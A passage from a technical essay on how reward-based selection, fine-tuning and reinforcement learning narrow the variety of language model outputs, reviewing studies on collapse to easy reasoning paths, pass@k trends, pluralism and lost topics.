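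$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right]\;\xrightarrow{K\to\infty}\;p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where p_t is the model after t rounds and the x_j are the competing candidates. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and fits the selected data exactly. It also assumes that rewards have an upper limit r*, and that the starting model gives some probability to responses with rewards arbitrarily close to it. Under these conditions,

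$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r^{*}}}$$

The average therefore rises every round as long as rewards still vary. Because it can't exceed e^(r*), the variance must shrink to zero, leaving only responses with the maximum reward.

More than one answer can remain when the variance in reward reaches zero. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to the starting model restricted to the maximum-reward responses, provided the starting model gives those responses a positive total probability. With a verifier, every correct answer has the maximum reward, so correct algebraic and geometric solutions should keep their original ratio. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so the loop can converge to far fewer responses.

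When K is large, t rounds of this loop give the same distribution as RL with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. The rows for β = 0.1 and β = 0.02 in the earlier table of exponential weights therefore also give the shares of A, B and C after ten and fifty rounds of selection.

### Mixing in original data

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop that adds original data in every round:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\lambda\,\tilde p_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

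Here p_ref is the original distribution, which can be real data or samples from the starting model, and p̃_t is the distribution of the newly selected responses. The setting λ is the ratio of selected to original data.

Suppose a model initially gives the Rayleigh answer and the viewer's-side explanation equally often, and they score 2.0 and 1.9 respectively. The table shows the Rayleigh answer's share under the judge's probabilistic choice from a large pool and under best-of-four, both without original data and with an equal amount of it (λ = 1).

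| Round | Probabilistic choice | With half original data | Best of four | With half original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | 55% | 52% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | 73% | 52% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 50 | 99% | 52% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Without original data, even a gap of 0.1 eventually eliminates the viewer's-side explanation. Including original data makes the shares settle instead, because the update keeps each response at or above 1/(1 + λ) of its original probability, regardless of the reward model's scores. At λ = 1, for example, an answer type that began at 50% always keeps at least 25%.

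By the theorem for this version, the average of e^r stays above its starting value in every round. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original distribution is also at most −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). This condition is restrictive because it requires selected responses to make up less than 1/K of the training data.

Keeping a fixed share of original data in the training set also preserves the errors in that data. If 10% of the original responses contain an error and original data makes up half of the training set, at least 5% of the training set will contain errors. A developer can remove most of these errors by cleaning the original data first.

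Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions became increasingly unequal, even though the reward was not tied to any particular class. When the training mix was two parts original data to one part selected images, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

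### Alternating between reward models

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) shows that a training loop can keep several answer types without original data if the developer randomly picks one of two reward functions at each selection step, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If the two rewards favour clearly different responses, the model converges toward a mixture in which the share of responses favoured by the first reward is close to q.

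Using two rewards that favour different answer types preserves both types only if the rewards differ enough. Suppose each reward scores a different type higher by a gap g, and the first reward applies 70% of the time and the second 30%. When the second type is rare and the pool is large, each round multiplies its share by 0.3e^g + 0.7e^(−g). This factor exceeds 1 only if g is above about 0.85, so at a gap of 0.1 the second type disappears. At a gap of 3, the bounds from Falahati and colleagues put its long-run share between 26% and 32%.

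The proof also assumes that responses in neither favoured group lose probability in every round. Alternating therefore preserves the types of response that score near the top under at least one reward, while the others still vanish.

### Repeated filtering against reinforcement learning

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated filtering with RL on mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four responses each. Its version of RAFT trained only on responses that a verifier, rather than a learned reward model, marked as correct. RAFT++ added importance weighting and clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The main RL baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes each response more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average for the same prompt.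 The figures are average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but the entropy of its outputs also fell much faster. RAFT++'s progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration, since a model with low entropy is less likely to produce different lines of reasoning.

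An experiment with the clipping limit supports this. RAFT++ normally stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the response was generated. A token at 1% therefore stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise almost to 100%. Raising the limit to 1.28 lets rare tokens become more likely before the limit stops them. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved results later in training.

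The researchers conclude that negative examples help maintain exploration, but GRPO and RAFT also differ in how they treat prompts the model has already mastered. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, each one's reward equals the group average, so the prompt provides no training signal under GRPO. RAFT trains on all four. At a pass rate of 90%, all four are correct 66% of the time, and the extra training could make the model's responses less varied without teaching it anything new. In a related test of a simpler RL algorithm, removing prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong also gave better-behaved entropy.

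Some of the entropy loss was desirable, because accuracy more than doubled and many wrong answers disappeared. The study doesn't report how many distinct correct methods remained. Still, a verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so a reward model's bias toward one style can't explain the drop in entropy.

### Why repeated selection favours easy reasoning paths

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*. They represent reasoning as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A path is easy if every step has high probability, and hard if at least one step is improbable. Several paths can be valid for a task, but a given question may need a specific one. They assume that paths the model takes more often are also correct for more questions.

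Suppose 90% of questions need the easy path and 10% need the hard one, and the model takes the easy path 90% of the time and the hard path 10% of the time, regardless of the question. If a verifier keeps every correct response, the kept responses that use the easy path make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all attempts, and those that use the hard path make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. After one round of fine-tuning on the kept responses, the hard path's share falls from 10% to 1.2%. After a second round it is 0.14%, so the model fails nearly every question that needs the hard path.

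This doesn't contradict the theorem from Ferbach and colleagues. Every correct response gets the same reward, but the average reward across all questions is 0.9 for the easy path and only 0.1 for the hard path. Selection depends on those averages because the model in this example can't distinguish between the questions.

Bu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, enough training makes the probability of every hard path arbitrarily low under RAFT, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. Their formula for RAFT also differentiates through the sampling of the responses, whereas in ordinary practice SFT treats them as fixed data. The conclusion still applies to filtering with constantly refreshed samples, because one small SFT step on correct responses has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0.

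The researchers also simulated a small chain with two tasks and trained on only one of them. The percentages below are shares of all generated paths for that task.

| Method | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Rejecting easy questions | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

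Before training, 27% of the valid paths were hard ones. Both remedies kept that share at about 26%, while RAFT cut it to 2.4%. But the remedies left a third or more of the paths invalid, so they preserved variety partly by optimising less. RAFT also reduced the share of valid paths on the untrained task from 21% to 3%.

The biggest simplification is that the model can't learn which questions need which path. A real language model reads the question, so correct solutions to hard questions could teach it when to use the rarer path. The number of responses sampled per question also matters, because of the bias toward easy prompts. If the developer in the 90:10 example took 16 samples per question and kept one correct response to each, the hard path would level off at about 7%. With four samples, it would still disappear, because too few of the hard questions would have any correct response.

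### pass@1 and pass@k over training

If training makes a model more reliable on familiar problems but removes rarer solutions, pass@1 should rise and pass@k should fall at large k. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. On CodeContests, pass@1 rose from 0.211 to 0.257 while pass@128 fell from 0.541 to 0.516. On a second benchmark, pass@1 rose from 0.211 to 0.268 while pass@128 fell from 0.510 to 0.493. The training method was GRPO with a reward for the share of tests passed, so these results are evidence about RL rather than SFT on filtered responses.

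*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent decline in pass@k in RL-trained models, but it only measured k up to 10. If training cuts the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, pass@10 falls from 10% to 1%, while pass@128 falls from 72% to 12%. Gains on other problems can easily hide the smaller drop in pass@10.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of repeated SFT. In each round, the current model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and the researchers discarded any that didn't match the known answer. They then fine-tuned that model on 2,000 correct solutions, at most one per problem. They replaced the whole dataset each round. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 500 GSM8K test problems.

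| Round | pass@1 | pass@20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 76.0 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 30.5 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | 25.6 |

pass@20 rose in the first round and then stayed level, so four rounds didn't reduce the range of problems the model could solve in 20 attempts. Without the correctness filter, a single round on 2,000 solutions lowered pass@20 to 71.6. On CodeContests, the same model solved 8 of 140 problems within 50 attempts before training, and 10, 13, 13 and 11 after successive rounds. The final drop is only two problems.

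Costello and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as a form of mode collapse and say that the model's outputs became less varied, but they don't report a direct measure of variety. The gap would also shrink if the model made fewer careless mistakes. Their experiment also fits the calculation for the Markov-chain example, since allowing only one solution per problem limits how much the easy problems contribute to the training data.

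*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the variety of solutions in each round of expert iteration, which repeatedly samples solutions and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Diversity rose over the first two rounds and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve slightly. Counting distinct texts would have missed the decline in the diversity of the 13-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces, because even after four rounds no two of its sampled solutions were identical word for word.

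### What slows the narrowing

Costello and colleagues' results include indirect evidence for using original data. Training the same Gemma model on 6,000 human-written solutions gave a pass@20 of 85.6, higher than any round of self-generated data. But pass@1 was 44.0, well below the 57.6 from repeated selection. The researchers didn't test whether training on a mixture of human-written and self-generated solutions would keep most of both gains.

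In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics solutions in three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary language, so they could track each format's share during later training. With PPO, a 150-million-parameter model soon used one format almost exclusively, and pass@64 declined toward the end of training. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still wrote some solutions in another format, pass@1 was similar, and pass@64 remained stable. Retraining from the base model is another option.

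Zhao and colleagues also ran three rounds of expert iteration, sampling 64 solutions per problem from the latest model but always fine-tuning the original base model. The mix of formats shifted only modestly. They suggest that restarting from the base model preserved the mix, but they didn't compare this with continuing from the latest model. Weaker optimisation could also explain the modest shift, since expert iteration stayed below 45% accuracy in one setting, compared with almost 60% for PPO.

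In theory, restarting from the base model each round makes no difference if training fits the selected data exactly, because the result then depends only on the data. In practice, restarting can help because short training preserves some of the base model's behavior, and because training steps don't accumulate across rounds. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that longer SFT alone steadily reduced the variety of a model's answers, arithmetic steps and meanings. An experiment on repeated selection therefore needs a control trained for equally long on the first round's data.

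Some developers pool data from several rounds. *EvolveSearch* (2025), a system for training search agents, fine-tunes the base model on attempts from the current and previous rounds. *Llama 2* used the best samples from earlier rounds to fix its poetry problem. Pooling slows the loss of diversity, but the first round's share of the data shrinks as rounds accumulate. If two answer types start out equally common and best-of-four always favours one, the other makes up about 0.6% of the pooled data after ten rounds. Including a fixed share of unselected original data would keep the disfavoured type at a constant level.

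There is some evidence that fresh prompts help maintain diversity across prompts. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) reports that generating new tasks from a model's earlier attempts restored much of the task variety that a GRPO baseline had lost, though this was in RL rather than fine-tuning on selected responses. New prompts don't necessarily make responses to the same prompt more varied, and selecting for variety does this more directly. In *DIVE* (2025), a self-improvement method designed for diversity produced more varied responses than the ordinary loop in every round on six measures, and the difference grew over time.

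The simplest precaution is to stop early. Of the 15.7 points that Costello and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model gained, 10.6 came in the first round and only 0.7 in the last. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains models to rewrite formal proofs using preference data, made most of its progress in the first two or three rounds. Results then levelled off or got worse, and the researchers think this happened because later rounds relied increasingly on narrower or noisier examples.

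## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

The usual diversity measures fall whether selection or training removes bad answers, merges several answers into one fuller answer, or removes good answers. Only the loss of good answers is clearly bad for readers.

Suppose a model answers the sky question with the Rayleigh explanation 30% of the time and the viewer's-side explanation 20% of the time. The other half of its answers are errors, all different from one another. Two random answers then differ in type 87% of the time. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning.

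| What fine-tuning did | Answers afterwards | Chance that two answers differ in type |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the errors | 60% Rayleigh, 40% viewer's-side | 48% |
| Merged the good answers | Every answer gives both explanations | 0% |
| Eliminated a good answer | Every answer gives only the Rayleigh explanation | 0% |

Removing the errors cuts diversity almost in half, although both good explanations survive in their original ratio. Diversity falls to zero if every answer combines the two explanations, but also if every answer gives the same one, so researchers can't tell from the score whether readers get both explanations or only one. They have to check which answers are good and compare what they contain.

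### One long answer in place of several short ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that removal and merging explain most of the drop in variety. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on two sets of open-ended questions, one of which contains 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. They also tested the base model with three example answers in its input, which improves its responses without training. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. Self-similarity is the share of word stems that two responses have in common, averaged over pairs from five responses to the same question.

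| Model, on disputed questions | Words per response | Helpfulness | Depth | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 37 | 2.21 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | 203 | 4.00 | 3.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 4.78 | 4.48 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 4.37 | 3.08 | 0.45 |

The chat model's responses were much longer and deeper than the base model's, and also more alike. Length alone could account for some of the similarity. Suppose a topic has 200 relevant words. If two short responses each use 20 of them at random, about 5% of the words that appear in either response appear in both. If two long responses each use 100, about 33% do. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were the most alike at only 98 words, so a model's responses can be repetitive without being long or comprehensive.

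To test whether fine-tuning had suppressed useful content, Lake and colleagues compared each chat response with five base-model responses. They measured how many words each pair shared, and GPT-4 rated how helpful the base response was and how fully the chat response covered its information. Few helpful base responses contained information missing from the chat response. Base responses with a lot of such information were mostly unhelpful, which suggests that the chat model had dropped irrelevant or poor material.

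This is reasonable evidence that the chat model had not lost much common, useful content. It is weaker evidence about rare content, because a viewpoint that appears in 5% of the base model's responses has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five responses. The helpfulness rating also applies to the whole response. A rambling answer with one valuable point that the chat model never makes could get a low rating, and the test would then understate the loss of that point.

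The positions taken in the responses also changed. GPT-4 classified each response to a disputed question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model responses took one side, while the chat model's responses shifted strongly toward "both" and were more consistent with each other. Someone who asked the base model several times might get arguments for each side in separate answers, whereas the chat model usually gave both sides in one answer.

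Lake and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat model's answers by prompting the base model alone. They gave it example answers and a summary of the chat response. On general open-ended questions, the closest of five base model responses had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat response, while two chat responses had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. The comparison is lenient, because it sets the best of five against an average and the summary reveals much of the content. Still, it suggests that the chat model's answers were already largely within the base model's range.

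### Covering the views and matching a population

The two kinds of pluralism in that paper's title come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model has Overton pluralism if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

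Suppose 70% of a country's adults would answer yes to a question and the rest would answer no. A model that says yes 70% of the time and no the rest of the time has distributional pluralism for that population. A model that explains both positions every time has Overton pluralism. A model that says yes half the time is more varied than the population but doesn't match it. Lake and colleagues use "distributional" more loosely, for any diversity of information across repeated responses, so their results don't show that the base model represented any real population well.

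Sorensen and colleagues compared models with survey respondents on multiple-choice questions, using a distance that is zero when the model chooses each option as often as the population does. For US respondents to a set of global opinion questions, the distance rose from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 afterwards for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models' answers also became less varied. Merging two views into one answer can't explain this, because the models had to pick a single option.

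Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement, either. One of the disputed questions Lake and colleagues used is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. An answer that gives each side equal weight would be less informative than a plain no. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support each view has.

Even when both views are reasonable, merged answers can all present them with the same order, emphasis and form. Suppose people ask a model whether their city should ban cars from its centre. The base model argues for the ban half the time and against it the other half. After fine-tuning, the model always opens with cleaner air, spends 300 words on the benefits and 50 on the costs, and ends by recommending a trial. A classifier would label every response as covering both sides. Each reader now learns about both sides, but nobody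 sees the case against the ban made first or at length.

Lake and colleagues' tests of content and stance would not detect this change. Researchers could look for it by collecting several responses to the same prompt and recording which view comes first, how many words each view gets and what each response recommends. They could also ask readers which side seemed stronger. If the results barely vary between responses, merging has preserved the arguments but not the variety of ways to weigh them.

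A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores may select the response that combines the most points. A developer can check whether that response covers the points in the good responses it replaced. If it does, the training set has lost little content. A single poem or one-sentence answer can rarely cover what the other good responses contain, so dropping them usually loses something.

### Variety among correct answers

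When a program can check the answers, researchers can discard the wrong ones and measure how much variety remains. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt.

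Two lines of models went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and then RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The researchers removed the reasoning and measured diversity only in the final answers. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

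| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think SFT data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct training began from the Think model after SFT, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's own SFT stage raised this to 62%. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT can make a model more varied when its training data is more varied. But the datasets also differed in content and format, so the number of sources may not be the only cause.

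The experiment compares different mixtures of training data, and none of its comparisons changes the selection rule while keeping the prompts and candidate responses the same. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of how much diversity best-of-n removes.

To separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers, the researchers measured diversity among all responses, D_all, and among correct responses only, D_correct. The share of the fall that persists among correct answers is

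$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{trained}}}$$

If diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all responses and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, the drop among correct responses is half as large. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What counts as correct | Share of the fall that persists |
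|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with format rules) | The response follows the rules | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | The final answer is right | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | The program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | The program passes its tests | Under 10% |

The IFEval figure, which looks like the strongest evidence that good answers disappeared, depends on a weak definition of a good answer. A response can follow a rule about length or formatting and still be irrelevant or dull, so part of the 83% could come from removing poor responses. The mathematics figures have the same problem to a lesser degree, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer.

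The low HumanEval figure may be misleading in the other direction, because it is based on general text embeddings, which can miss differences in how programs work. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, they found Think's solutions much more alike than the base model's. However, the scores they use to illustrate this come from different benchmarks (0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP), so the size of the gap on any one benchmark is unclear.

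Comparing a weak model with a strong one is also difficult because they give different numbers of correct responses. Variety can be measured only on prompts with at least two correct responses, so the base model's figure may cover fewer and easier prompts. On the prompts that count, the base model averaged 1.7 effective types among about 8.5 correct responses out of 16, while the trained models had 1.3 to 1.6, with about 15 correct on grade-school mathematics. A larger sample has more chances to include a rare type, so the difference would probably be bigger if each model had the same number of correct responses.

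Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When the researchers made the final Think model answer without reasoning, its diversity on news summaries rose from 0.091 to 0.220, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279. This is an exception to their conclusion that suppressing the reasoning does not recover diversity. But an AI judge's ratings of the summaries' quality fell by 48%, so much of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

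A developer can use the same decomposition on a reward-selected training set before fine-tuning. In the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by algebra or geometry, the correct answers contain 1.8 effective types before selection and 1.5 after best-of-four selection with a reward model that always scores algebra higher. Some of the lost variety was therefore among correct answers.

### SFT, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

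The comparison by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to isolating the reward model's effect, because best-of-n and RL used the same one. Besides their main LLaMA experiments, they trained models from OPT, an older open family. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, within-prompt embedding diversity was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RL. Across-prompt diversity was 0.73 after both SFT and RL, and 0.71 with best-of-n.

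Like the main results, the OPT results don't include within-prompt diversity for best-of-n. Across-prompt diversity can't substitute for it, because it uses only one response per prompt and could stay the same even if best-of-n gave the same type of answer to a prompt every time. To measure within-prompt diversity for best-of-16, the researchers would have needed 16 selected responses per prompt, each chosen from 16 candidates, for a total of 256 candidates.

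Best-of-16 also produced better summaries than RL in the LLaMA experiments, according to GPT-4. On instruction following, RL produced the better responses, and the researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity, though they suspect their measures work poorly on long responses. On summaries, a stronger KL penalty reduced within-prompt diversity even further, although in theory it should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point.

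These experiments did not separate good summaries from bad ones either, so some of the within-prompt variety that RL removed may have come from summaries that left out the main point. But the fall from 0.45 to 0.06 left so little variety that RL probably also removed different ways of writing a good summary.

### Which topics disappear

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) tracks individual topics to identify what is missing, which a diversity score doesn't do. The researchers asked base and post-trained versions of eight open model families for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and 50 responses to each. A language model extracted the key terms, and the researchers grouped them into 48 topics, partly by hand.

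Post-training made renewable energy more common and made political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less common. For the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base models. The researchers describe the topic as about 45 times more likely to appear, which treats odds as probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 30% of its responses, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 95%, about three times the original share.

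Post-training can nearly eliminate rare topics. In a second experiment, on poverty and homelessness, it multiplied the odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 0.045, which would reduce a topic from 10% of responses to about 0.5%. Mentions of universal basic income and job retraining became more common.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lake and colleagues, who found little useful content missing after post-training. Response length could explain much of the difference. In the sample climate prompt, the user asks for one sentence, which leaves little room to merge several solutions. Post-trained models also tended to answer more concisely, so they may have named fewer solutions per response. The user also asks for the best solution, so a model that consistently names one is following the request. The same model might cover political approaches in a longer answer.

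The experiment also doesn't establish that the missing topics were good solutions. Peter and colleagues note that some exclusions may be desirable, and they base their argument that social and political change matters on the climate literature rather than the models' outputs. Newer models also don't all narrow in the same direction. Four recent models from major developers mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing much more often than the earlier post-trained models did, but mentioned alternative economic systems even less. Asking these models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering brought back some of the missing topics, but only to a limited extent.

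A developer who selects short responses by reward can check for lost variety by counting topics. If landlord reform appears in 8% of the good candidates but 0.5% of the selected responses, the selection rule has nearly removed it. Someone who knows the subject can then decide whether that is a problem.

### Models with too much variety

Most of these studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which may have been too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with a target population instead. It divides the model's collision probability (how often two responses match) by the target's. The model varies too little if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

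Suppose a developer wants 80% of responses to be of type A and 20% of type B, but the model writes each half the time. If the reward model always scores A higher, a little selection brings the mix closer to the target, but heavier selection pushes the share of A above 80%.

| Candidates per prompt | Type A | Type B | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
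| 3 | 88% | 13% | 1.15 |

Best-of-two lowers diversity, but the variety lost here was unwanted. However, a ratio of 1 isn't enough on its own, because a model that wrote type A 20% of the time and type B 80% of the time would also have a ratio of 1, even though its proportions are reversed.

In the paper's programming experiment, the median ratios before fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from wrong solutions.

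### What narrowing costs on different tasks

Narrowing does the least harm when a question has one right answer and the user wants to see it once. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the Olmo 3 Think model was right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model. When given 16 attempts at each problem, every model solved 94% to 97% of them. Think had become far more reliable and showed little sign of having lost the ability to solve any of the problems.

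Variety is more useful when a system samples repeatedly and can recognise a good result. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems on a single attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct was ahead, at 98.2% to 95.7%. The gap at 16 attempts is only four problems out of 164, but it is what one would expect if Think's attempts were more alike.

A system that can't check answers can take a majority vote instead, and then the variety that matters is among the wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time. The first is right on 40% of its attempts at every problem, and its errors are scattered over many different answers. The right answer is then usually the most common, so voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. The second always solves the same 40% of problems and repeats one wrong answer to each of the others, so its accuracy stays at 40% with voting.

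Karouzos and colleagues tested two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting, which picks the most common answer among 16 responses, raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for one model and 7 for the other. The model that gained more also had twice as much variety among its correct responses, but that may not have caused the larger gain, since voting counts only final answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

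In creative writing, individual users benefit from the training, but users as a group get less varied stories. On story prompts, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of story types among 16 responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. If the types were equally common, two people who gave the same prompt would get the same type of story 38% of the time instead of 14%. Think's wording became much more varied over the same training, so a developer who measured only distinct n-grams would have missed the drop in story types.

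The stories don't show that better writing requires less variety. Models trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept nearly all of the base model's variety on these prompts, but their stories were no better than the base model's. None of their rewards measured story quality, so we can't use these models to judge whether training can improve stories while keeping their variety.

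The loss of good answers is hardest to measure on contested questions, where it may also matter most. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think's embedding diversity fell by 78%. According to a separate model that compared their claims, Think's responses to the same prompt still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's responses did not. Think may have kept a range of opinions while expressing them in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent. To tell which, researchers would have to label the position each response takes and how well the response supports it.
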